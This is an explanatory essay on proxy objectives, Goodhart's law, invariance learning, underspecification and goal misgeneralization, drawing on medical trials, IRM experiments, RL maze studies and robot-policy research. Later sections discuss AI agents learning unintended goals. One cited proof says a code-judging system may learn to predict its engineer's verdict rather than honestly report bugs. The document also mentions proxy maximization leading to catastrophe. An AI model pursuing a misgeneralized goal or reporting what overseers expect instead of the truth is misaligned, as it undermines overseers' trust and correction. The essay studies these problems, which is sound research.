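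The investigators recruited 2,309 heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and first gave them one of three drugs. Only the 1,727 patients whose extra beats the drug suppressed entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. A failure to improve the proxy therefore could not explain the result.

After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients who received encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 who received a placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, which Journal Watch summarised, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo.

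CAST showed that suppressing extra beats with these two drugs did not make patients safer, so the drugs presumably did harm in some way that the count of extra beats didn't capture. The trial did not show that extra beats are a poor predictor, and a doctor could still use them to decide which patients to watch more closely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended the result to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied.

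### When the proxy becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control, an observation now called Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four ways this happens. Unlike a system that only predicts, a system that optimizes picks or creates cases in which the proxy is high, and these may differ from the cases in which anyone checked the proxy.

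In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy also selects for luck. Suppose the proxy is M = G + e, where G is the goal and e is independent random error. If both follow normal distributions with a mean of 0 and the same variance, then

E[G | M = m] = m/2,

so a candidate who scores 4 should be worth about 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate may still be the best bet here, and a team that knows the size of the error can allow for it, so the usual result is disappointment rather than harm.

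*Extremal* Goodhart is less predictable, because searching for high proxy values leads to cases where the proxy's usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Similarly, a robot that scored each spot by the amount of yellow paint might do well on ordinary markings. If it searched the whole warehouse for the highest score, it might stop at a spilled tin of paint.

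The *causal* kind arises when someone changes the proxy, or something connected to it, and the goal doesn't change with it. Painting a marking on a blank stretch of floor does not create a door. In CAST, for example, the drugs changed the heartbeat count without bringing the expected benefit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that a reward model can cause the same problem if it favours long answers because informative ones tend to be long.

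*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people or systems with goals of their own. If forklift drivers learn that the robot stops at paint, one of them may paint a marking next to their workstation to save themselves a trip. The 3% error rate doesn't include this risk, because the company measured it before anyone had a reason to paint.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes a field experiment in Kenya that tested how people respond to such an incentive. An app installed by 1,557 people used their phone behaviour to decide on cash payments, much as some lenders use it to decide on loans. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) recounts that participants earned a reward if the app guessed that they had a high income. When they could see how the rule weighted each behaviour, they tended to change their behaviour in ways that raised their score, though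 responses varied widely. When the rule was hidden, they often didn't change their behaviour in a direction that would help. So a proxy may hold up for a while because people don't know how it works, and it may fail once they find out.

How much harm optimization does depends on the proxy and on how hard a system pushes it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect depends critically on the distribution of the gap between proxy and goal. If very large gaps are common enough, pushing the proxy too far can damage the goal, while in milder cases it stops helping. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a proxy can help an agent of limited ability improve on present performance, but that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy reward would cause a catastrophe. A proxy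 that worked for one system may therefore need retesting for a more capable one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly argues that a proxy needs validation under the optimization pressures it will guide, though it notes that not every proxy becomes harmful.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this idea into a training method. It calls a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy (an existing way of behaving). In a simulation of a few self-driving cars among human drivers, the base policy imitated human driving, the proxy was average speed, and the true goal was to shorten everyone's total commute. Faster traffic was correlated with shorter commutes as long as the cars drove like people. Training the cars to maximise speed broke that correlation, and commutes became longer than under the base policy.

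They then added a penalty for reaching situations the base policy would rarely reach. With the right kind of penalty, the trained systems did better than the base policy by the true measure, in traffic and in simulations of pandemic control, blood glucose control and language model training. The stronger the original correlation, the smaller the penalty can be. But someone has to measure the true goal at least some of the time to know how strong the correlation is.

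## Does causal invariance pick out the legitimate cues?

A proxy is safest when its relation to the goal holds everywhere the system will be used. Researchers in invariance learning look for such proxies by comparing training data from several environments, which are different sources or sets of conditions, such as hospitals, countries or warehouses. A relation is invariant if it is the same in every environment.

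A cue is legitimate if using it agrees with the intended goal. It may define the goal, as a stop line does, it may be needed to judge the goal, as the word "not" is in a film review, or it may be acceptable evidence of the goal. If the legitimate cues were exactly the invariant ones, an algorithm could find them without anyone having to ask the designers what they wanted.

### Why causes should be stable

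Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use the example of classifying photographs of cows and camels. Most cows are photographed in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so a network can learn to label green landscapes "cow" and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country are on grass, and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but differs in strength, whereas a cow's shape should identify it equally well in both. Developers usually shuffle all their data together before training, which destroys the information about which links vary between countries.

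The causal argument is more general. If a model sees all the direct causes of a label, and the process by which they produce the label doesn't change, then the causes predict the label in the same way however much else changes. The effects of a label offer no such guarantee. In a small example, X₁ is a cause of the label Y, and X₂ is an effect of it:

Y = X₁ + noise

X₂ = Y + noise

The variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y is σ², which differs between environments, while the noise in X₂ always has a variance of 1. The best prediction from the cause alone is simply X₁, in every environment. The best prediction from both features is

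X₁/(σ² + 1) + σ²X₂/(σ² + 1).

The effect should get a weight of 0.91 when σ² is 10 but only 0.09 when σ² is 0.1, so a model trained in the first environment would rely on it far too much in the second. But when σ² is 10, discarding the effect and using the cause alone raises the mean squared error from 0.91 to 10.

### Invariant risk minimization

Nobody can sort the pixels of a photograph into causes and effects, so Arjovsky and colleagues have a network learn the features as well. A function Φ turns the input into a representation, a final rule w turns the representation into a prediction, and Rᵉ is the average error in environment e. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) solves

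minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w being the best possible rule on top of Φ in every training environment.

The network should predict as well as it can, but only from a representation for which the same final rule is best in every environment. If the representation includes grass, the best rule for the second country gives grass more weight than the best rule for the first, so the network has to leave grass out. For common measures of error, the constraint means that the expected label given the representation, E[Y | Φ(X)], must be the same in every environment.

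This problem is hard to solve directly, so the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1‖² ].

The gradient measures how quickly the error in one environment would change if the predictions there were rescaled. It is zero when no small rescaling would reduce the error. λ sets how much weight the penalty gets relative to accuracy.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on a coloured version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 another, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

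| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training produced a network that relied mainly on colour, while IRM produced one that relied mainly on shape. IRM did this without being given any information about which cue was which, and with two training environments that differed only modestly.

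But the objective doesn't refer to digits. Suppose the experimenters had flipped 10% of the labels in one environment and 40% in the other, and had made the colour match the final label 85% of the time in both. Colour would then have been the invariant cue instead of shape, and the same objective would have favoured a network that uses colour and ignores shape. The theory excludes this case by assuming that the label depends on its causes in the same way in every environment. Checking that assumption requires knowing what the causes are.

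The method also has technical problems. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) showed that IRM can need more environments than there are spurious features, even in a simple linear model. With nonlinear models, it can fail badly unless the test data resemble the training data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) showed that the practical version of IRM can miss the intended invariance even in very simple problems with unlimited data, and can then generalize worse than ordinary training. A model that is too simple can also discard a cause. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, Y = X² and X is spread evenly around zero. The only invariant straight line is Y = 0, so a linear model would discard X, the only cause of Y.

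### Changing the style of a text

Another approach compares versions of the same input. For example, a tester might rewrite a patient record in another hospital's style and check that the prediction stays the same. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) formalizes passing such a test as counterfactual invariance. Rewrites are often hard to produce, so the paper also derives signs of invariance that developers can measure in ordinary data and train for. Which sign applies depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

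In the patient records, the illness comes first and affects what the staff write. Suppose half the patients at a specialist clinic are ill, but only 10% at a general hospital. A classifier that ignores house style flags 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones at both places. Overall, it flags 50% of the patients at the clinic and 18% at the hospital. These overall rates should differ, because a larger share of the clinic's patients are ill. The sign of invariance here is that the rates match across the two places *among patients with the same diagnosis*.

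In other data the text comes before the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful. Suppose half the reviews on each of two websites are sound. Readers on the lenient site vote 90% of the sound reviews and 50% of the others helpful, while readers on the strict site vote 50% of the sound reviews and 10% of the others helpful. A classifier that ignores each site's style and picks out the sound reviews will pick half of all reviews on each site. But among reviews voted helpful, it will pick 64% on the lenient site and 83% on the strict one. In this kind of data, the sign of invariance is that the classifier's *overall* rates match across sites.

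A developer who trains for the wrong sign will penalise a classifier that already ignores style. The direction of causation is also sometimes disputed. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two students about MNIST. One cites the view that the label causes the pixels, because the writer first had a digit in mind. The other thinks most such problems run the opposite way, because people look at the pixels and then choose a label. The answer depends on whether the label stands for the digit the writer meant or the digit an annotator saw, which is partly a question about the goal.

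Counterfactual invariance also requires someone to choose which property shouldn't matter. The condition has the same form whether that property is a hospital's house style or the word "not".

### Stable is not the same as legitimate

Whether a cue is stable and whether it is legitimate are separate questions, so there are four combinations:

| | Legitimate cue | Illegitimate cue |
|---|---|---|
| Stable across environments | Kept, correctly: the shape of a cow | Kept, wrongly: a chest tube, for finding untreated collapsed lungs |
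| Unstable across environments | Dropped, wrongly: a stop line, across two states with different laws | Dropped, correctly: the grass behind a cow |

A chest tube may predict a collapsed lung about equally well in every hospital, so adding more hospitals to the training data would only make the tube look more trustworthy as a cue. A network that relied on it would still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

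The stop line has the opposite problem. Where there is also a crosswalk, the line is binding in New York but not in New Hampshire. Its relation to the right answer therefore varies between the two states, so an algorithm that compares them will drop it. A car trained this way would then break the law in New York. Conventions are especially likely to be dropped because they often differ from place to place.

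One remedy is to give the model the state as an input. The rule "stop at the line if this is New York" is correct in both environments, so the combined cue is invariant even though the line alone isn't. But this works only if the developers know that the state matters and the car can detect which state it is in.

The warehouse robot shows how much depends on the choice of environments. Suppose a developer trains it on data from three warehouses, and looks at how often operators approve a stop at a spot that has a marking, and at a spot that has a door:

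| Where the data come from | Approved at markings | Approved at doors | Invariant cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three warehouses of one firm | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | both |
| That firm and two that also paint storage areas yellow | 100%, 60%, 20% | 100%, 100%, 100% | door |
| That firm and two that have many disused doors | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 60%, 20% | marking |

(Operators never approve a stop at a spot that lacks the invariant cue.)

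The first firm is the same in every row. If its markings define where vehicles may stand, and the robot will only work there, then adding the firms in the second row removes the cue that defines the goal. Those firms should be added if the first firm cares about doors and plans to sell the robot to others. The developer has to make a judgement about the goal when deciding which differences between warehouses the right rule should hold across.

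Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they warn that splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable can introduce spurious correlations and destroy the invariance of interest. Their full set of environments includes hypothetical ones, such as one in which somebody switches off the Sun, but every environment must leave the label's relation to its causes intact. It is fairly clear what has to stay intact for a cow, but for a loading bay it depends on what makes a place a loading bay.

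### The price of using only causes

Even when a developer is right that a cue is unstable, dropping it can make predictions worse. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, including income, voting and diabetes. For each task, they trained models in some environments and tested them in others. Based on existing research, they chose a strict set of features that almost certainly affect the outcome and a larger set that arguably do.

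The diabetes data, for example, had 25 features, and the environments were racial groups. The strict set had four features: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. The larger set had 17, including obesity and diet, which can affect diabetes but can also change because of it. Another six features, including high blood pressure and health insurance, were probably effects of diabetes.

The models that used every feature had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in all 16 tasks, in familiar and new environments alike. In seven tasks, models restricted to the strict set often did little more than predict the most common answer. Accuracy usually fell in new environments whichever features the models used, but in seven tasks it fell significantly less for the models with all the features. In all five tasks where some features were clearly effects of the outcome, adding those features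 to the causes improved accuracy in new environments.

IRM and four related methods also never improved on ordinary models trained on the larger causal set in the eight tasks that had enough training environments to use them. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task. A few subsets significantly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. All of those subsets left out the skill that the question tested, which is surely a cause of the answer.

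This is strong evidence that discarding non-causal features is a poor general policy for data of this kind. But the comparison is somewhat lopsided, because in two intensive care tasks the strict set had 5 features and the full set 7,491, so the strict models lost a great deal of information of every kind. The study also measures accuracy, which doesn't settle whether a cue is legitimate. People with diabetes have a reason to get health insurance, because treatment is expensive, so insurance status may help a model predict who has a diagnosis. But insurance status would be of little use to a clinic looking for people with undiagnosed diabetes.

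### Why did the causes do so badly?

Nastl and Hardt say their results are consistent with the theory but show that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data. Causal relations themselves can vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but improved them much less in California.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied directly in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reexamining three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal, such as race and place of birth in predicting income, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between environments. For many of the other features, that relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the features were misclassified or that unmeasured factors were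 interfering. The theory guarantees stability only for a complete set of causes, and a dataset rarely contains them all.

*When Shift Happens* (2025) develops the second explanation. If a hidden factor affects both the features and the outcome, and is more common in some environments than in others, even true causes can predict the outcome differently across environments. The paper proves that good predictions then require relations specific to each environment, and that features that stand in for the hidden factor can help. *When Shifts Happen*, a later presentation of the work by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, reports results for one dataset. In new environments, a model built from decision trees was right 69.9% of the time with the strict causal features, 76.7% with the larger causal set and 77.0% with all features. With the same three sets, IRM was right 61.2%, 63.0% and 64.9%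 of the time.

The size of the shift matters as well. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work through a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. Between the old population and the new one, both causes and one of the symptoms shift by an amount t, while the other symptom stays as it was. The expected squared errors in the new population are:

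| Features the model uses | Error |
|---|---|
| The two causes | 1 |
| The causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 |
| Everything | 1/3 + t²/9 |

Using all the cues works best until t reaches about 1.22. At t = 3 its error is 1.33, which is worse than using the causes alone. The stable symptom is useful throughout, even though it is an effect of the disease. A developer who equated "legitimate" with "causal" would discard it and double the error.

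Kostin and colleagues note that data from the old population alone can't show which features will stay stable in the new one. In their example, IRM learns the same model as ordinary training on everything when the training data come from two populations that differ in only one of the causes. A few labelled cases from the new population help much more. In their simulations, four cases were usually enough to reject the unstable models when the shift was large, because those models were so far off. For medium shifts, eight cases worked noticeably better than four.

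### Insurance against the worst case

The best defence of invariance is that average accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Arjovsky and colleagues define their aim as minimising the error in the worst environment,

R(f) = max over e of Rᵉ(f),

where e ranges over every environment the model might meet. The results on coloured MNIST show the trade. Compared with ordinary training, IRM gave up 16.6 percentage points of accuracy in the training environments and gained 49.8 where the colours were reversed. If a quarter of all future environments had reversed colours, the two methods would be equally accurate on average. If reversals were rarer, ordinary training would have the higher average, but it would still be wrong more than 80% of the time wherever one occurred.

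Other experiments follow this pattern. In a simulation by Machlanski and colleagues, a model that used all the features did best when nothing changed, but a model that used only the cause did best when the other features' relation to the outcome changed sign. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) simulated the prediction of lung cancer from smoking, diet and lung volume. The model with all three features did slightly better on a second observational study, while the model with only smoking and diet did better on a randomised trial. In experiments on gene activity, *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) found that using an invariant subset of genes led to less severe mistakes than pooling all the data when someone had intervened on a non-causal gene. The method in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) was only competitive with its rivals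 on average accuracy, but it had the highest accuracy in the worst environment.

A benchmark may contain no environment bad enough to reveal this benefit. Salaudeen (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argues that a benchmark can reveal it only if the spurious correlation reverses or at least becomes much weaker. Nastl and Hardt used real differences between groups of people, hospitals and places, and few cues reverse from one American state to another, so their results are a good guide to ordinary changes but not to rare, drastic ones. But a developer usually can't check in advance whether an invariant model will still work after a drastic change. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, show that the known conditions that would guarantee success in new environments can't be verified with only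 a few training environments.

The warehouse company might want this kind of protection. A robot that ignored paint would make more mistakes at freshly painted sites, but it wouldn't drive past half the doors at a site where the paint had worn off. However, the protection is only against wrong predictions of the label, so it doesn't help with an illegitimate cue that predicts the label well everywhere.

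### Using unstable cues without labels

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) presents a method meant to keep the protection and recover the lost information. It trains one predictor on stable features and another on unstable ones. In a new environment without labels, the stable predictor assigns each example a provisional label, and the unstable predictor learns from these labels.

Many of the guesses will be wrong, but a formula corrects for that. Let U be the unstable feature, and let ε₀ and ε₁ be the shares of true 0s and true 1s that the guesses get right. Then

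P(Y = 1 | U) = [P(guess = 1 | U) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

Take the coloured digits again, and suppose that guesses based on shape are right 75% of the time for both labels. In the new environment, only 10% of red digits have the label 1, but the method doesn't know this. Among the red digits, the guess will be 1 in

0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30

of cases. The formula turns this into (0.30 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5 = 0.1, which is the true share. The method has found out what red means in the new environment without seeing a single label there. It then combines the two predictors, and accuracy can rise from 75%, the most that shape allows, to 90%.

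The proof requires three conditions. The stable features must have the same relation to the label in the new environment, and they must be at least slightly informative there. The stable and unstable features must also be independent among examples with the same label. The warehouse robot's camera and markings meet this last condition because the camera's mistakes are unrelated to the markings. The method also estimates ε₀ and ε₁ from the stable predictor's confidence, which must therefore be accurate.

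In a simulation that met the conditions, ordinary training scored 9.9% in the new environment, IRM 74.9% and the new method 89.2%. In a second simulation, which violated the independence condition, the new method still reached 88.6%. The gains were smaller on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where each style served in turn as the new environment. On sketches, the hardest case, accuracy was 65.4% with ordinary training, 69.7% with the new method's stable predictor alone and 71.8% after it adapted. On paintings, another method did better than the new one. On a set of medical images, all the methods performed about equally well once the researchers had tuned them properly.

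This method could recover many of the legitimate cues that IRM drops. A robot that recognised doors fairly well could learn what yellow paint means in each new warehouse and use it there. But the method recovers any unstable cue that predicts the label, whether or not anyone wants the system to use it. A filter for abusive messages could learn which minority group receives the most abuse on each new website, and then flag more innocent messages that mention that group.

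The unstable predictor is trained on the stable predictor's guesses, so errors in those guesses can carry over. If a network for detecting collapsed lungs has learned the chest tube as its stable cue, then in a new hospital its stable predictor will in effect predict who has a tube. The unstable predictor will then learn whatever else distinguishes treated patients in that hospital, and the network may become even more likely to miss patients whose collapsed lungs have not been treated.

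## Can training data show which cue was intended?

Doors and markings always occur together in the original warehouse, so ten thousand more approved stops there wouldn't show which of them the company cares about. This is underspecification, in which several models fit the training task equally well but behave differently elsewhere.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which model it returns can then depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that sets a training run's random choices, such as the network's starting weights. Researchers had studied versions of this idea for years before D'Amour, Heller and colleagues looked for underspecification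 in practical systems for vision, medicine and language.

Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, and infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D,

where β is the transmission rate and D is how many days a person stays infectious on average. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.1 a day. In the standard model, about 15% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. More precise early counts wouldn't help a forecaster choose between them, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would.

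Neural networks have the same problem on a larger scale. D'Amour and colleagues trained one image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

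They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. All the versions matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. These gender associations correlated with the real share of women in each profession at anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on gender much more than others, which the ordinary test did not reveal.

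D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data favour the wrong rule. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they think are cancerous. A network can classify photographs of lesions more accurately if it uses the ink, so training for accuracy pushes it to do so. In an underspecified task, the intended rule does as well on the training data as competing rules, but no better. The warehouse robot's task is underspecified, since its record is already perfect.

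### The yellow line and the yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues also built a maze game in which the agent had to choose between two visual cues, rather than between an object and a position as in CoinRun. In training, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed randomly in each maze. The test mazes contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem instead. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

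This was less clearly a mistake than the behavior in CoinRun. The test mazes contain no yellow line, and the original reward for reaching yellow lines doesn't determine whether a red line or a yellow gem is the better substitute.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. Like Langosco and colleagues, they make the label conditional, calling the result goal misgeneralization "if the designer of the system intended the goal to be a line". If the designer wanted yellow things, the agent that chose the yellow gem generalized correctly.

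They also found that the original test often hid the red line from the agent. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear completely in about half and the gem in only about 20%. The agent wasn't choosing colour over shape in levels where it couldn't see the line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler five-by-five maze with no dead ends and objects in pure colours. This cut the computing time for a training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents. Agents heading for one object accidentally stepped on another, invisible one about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated a choice rate of 80% as a full preference.

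They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 mazes. Most of the agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most remained good at navigating the mazes.

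It looks as if the same agents cared about colour in one test and shape in the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the explanation lies in how the agents receive images, as three separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is a combination of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by using only one of these two grids. An agent that uses the green grid can easily see a green line, but a red line barely stands out. On this hypothesis, its choices should look like this:

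| Grid the agent uses | Red line or yellow gem? | Green line or yellow gem? |
|---|---|---|
| Red | line | gem |
| Green | gem | line |

This doesn't yet explain why so few agents preferred the red line. The researchers suspected the background textures, whose colours are unevenly spread across the three grids. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike. When these agents chose between a red line and a green line, those with a preference split roughly evenly. An agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the gem over the red line.

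Much of what looked like a preference for colour or shape came from an arbitrary choice of grid, which could change with the random seed. Two agents trained with the same procedure could learn to reach the yellow line equally well and then make opposite choices in the test.

The explanation is incomplete, however. The researchers trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible in only one grid. They expected no misgeneralization, but when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, and the researchers don't know why. There were also rare exceptions. Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, so someone who trained a few agents would probably never have seen this behaviour.

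The experiments used small networks in a toy maze, and real photographs rarely contain pure colours. Still, the results show that a designer's list of possible goals can omit the rule a system learned. The warehouse robot's goal has three obvious readings, but the robot might have learned a fourth from its camera images, such as stopping at any large bright patch near the floor.

### Two stories behind the same data

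Invariance learning tries to settle such ties by finding the cue that is stable across environments. Most of these methods depend on the choice of environments and need to know which environment each example came from. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that researchers can't identify the stable cue from pooled data that lacks this information unless they add assumptions.

In their example, there are two cues, X₁ and X₂, and a label, each of which is either 0 or 1. The data come in equal parts from environments A and B. Here are two causal models of how the data might have arisen:

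| | X₁ matches the label | X₂ matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, environment A | 75% | 80% |
| Model 1, environment B | 75% | 90% |
| Model 2, environment A | 80% | 85% |
| Model 2, environment B | 70% | 85% |

In model 1, X₁ is a stable cause of the label and X₂ is an unstable effect of it. In model 2, the roles are reversed. Both models produce the same percentages in the pooled data. X₁ matches the label in 75% of cases and X₂ matches it in 85%. Both cues match in 63.75% of cases, only X₁ in 11.25%, only X₂ in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. Collecting more pooled data would only confirm these percentages.

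Lin and colleagues tested several methods on the coloured digits, where shape is stable, and on a new version in which colour is stable. In both tests, the unstable cue matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Accuracy in the test environment | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which infers the environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which receives the environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
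| Ordinary training on the stable cue alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL assumes that an ordinary model relies mainly on the unstable cue, then looks for environments in which that cue's relation to the label changes. This assumption is right in the usual version, where shape is the stable cue, but wrong when colour is stable. If the researchers had tested only the usual version, EIIL would have seemed to solve the problem.

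Lin and colleagues' own method needs extra information about each example, such as the time or place of recording, to infer the environments. This can help identify the stable cue, but not the intended one. If the designers of the new version wanted a network that reads digits, the network that scored 84.7% with IRM would have learned the wrong task.

### Why correct feedback is not enough

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result. The paper is about whether developers can train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, but part of its argument applies to any goal.

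Let U be the utility function that developers use in training, which scores outcomes, and let Ũ be a different one. Let S be the set of conditions available for training. The training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between U and Ũ if

the best policies under U = the best policies under Ũ, for every condition σ in S.

The other goal, Ũ, diverges substantially from U if, under some condition, every policy that is best by Ũ is very bad by U. For the warehouse robot, U might reward stopping at doors and Ũ might reward stopping at markings. The same behaviour is best by both goals in the original warehouse, but not in a warehouse with unmarked doors and stray markings.

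Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method may return any agent that is fully capable in training, it may return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The proof has four steps:

1. Take an agent that does whatever is best by Ũ under every possible condition.
2. Under the training conditions, whatever is best by Ũ is also best by U, so this agent performs perfectly in training.
3. The training method may return any agent that performs perfectly in training, so it may return this one.
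4. Under a condition where the goals diverge, this agent still does what is best by Ũ, which is very bad by U.

The feedback is correct throughout. It doesn't correct the agent because the agent makes no mistakes until training is over.

The crucial assumption is that the training method is *indifferent* between the two agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could return either. A method that trains an agent until it reaches a certain level of skill is not indifferent between skilled and unskilled agents, but it may be indifferent between two equally skilled agents with different goals.

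Real training methods usually favour some solutions over others. In the mazes with textured backgrounds, for example, most agents preferred the gem to the red line. The proof therefore shows that the wrong goal is possible, not that it is likely, and it doesn't apply if the developers know that their method favours the right one. Since both agents receive the same feedback, the preference has to come from something else, such as the network's design or its earlier training. In the mazes, it seems to have come from the colours of the background textures, which had nothing to do with the intended goal.

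Conversely, if the company wanted the robot to stop at markings, training in the original warehouse might produce a robot that stops at doors.

Friedl and colleagues apply the result to a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels training examples that are easy enough for the engineer to get right. The system could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. The two rules give the same answers throughout training and differ only when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to find. The designers know exactly which rule they want, but they can't use these labels to distinguish it from the other. The problem is worse if the engineer makes predictable mistakes in training, because then a fully capable system has to copy the engineer's judgement to get the best score.

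### Data that separate the cues

Developers can remove the ambiguity by adding situations in which the possible goals call for different behaviour. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied this ambiguity in robot arms that follow written instructions. Large robot datasets combine many smaller collections, and each collection tends to have its own cameras, backgrounds and tasks. A robot can therefore often tell what to do from the background without using the instruction. The researchers told three models to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, and all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task they had learned from a different collection.

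Xing and colleagues calculate how strongly a task u and a viewpoint v are linked in a simple case, where two equally large collections have no tasks or viewpoints in common. Their measure is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each fully determines the other:

Ī(u, v) = 4/(C + 4).

C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two collections, measured as entropy in bits. If each collection has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is 1. If each has four tasks and four viewpoints, all equally common, C is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. More variety within the collections weakens the link further but can't remove it while the collections have nothing in common.

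The researchers then tested a remedy on a real robot arm controlled by the model π₀. In the training data, one instruction always came with one camera viewpoint and a second with another. When the researchers swapped the viewpoints, the robot succeeded only 20% of the time and often did the task that went with the viewpoint. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, the success rate rose to 75% and the robot stopped choosing its task by viewpoint.

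The new demonstrations never showed either of the original instructions from its swapped viewpoint. They showed only that one viewpoint could go with different tasks, and the model applied this to the original instructions too. Developers may therefore not need to demonstrate every conflict case. Another remedy, adding artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint, raised the success rate to 55%.

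Adding variety in the wrong way can make the problem worse. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. One model's success rate on new combinations fell to zero, because the viewpoint now identified the exact task.

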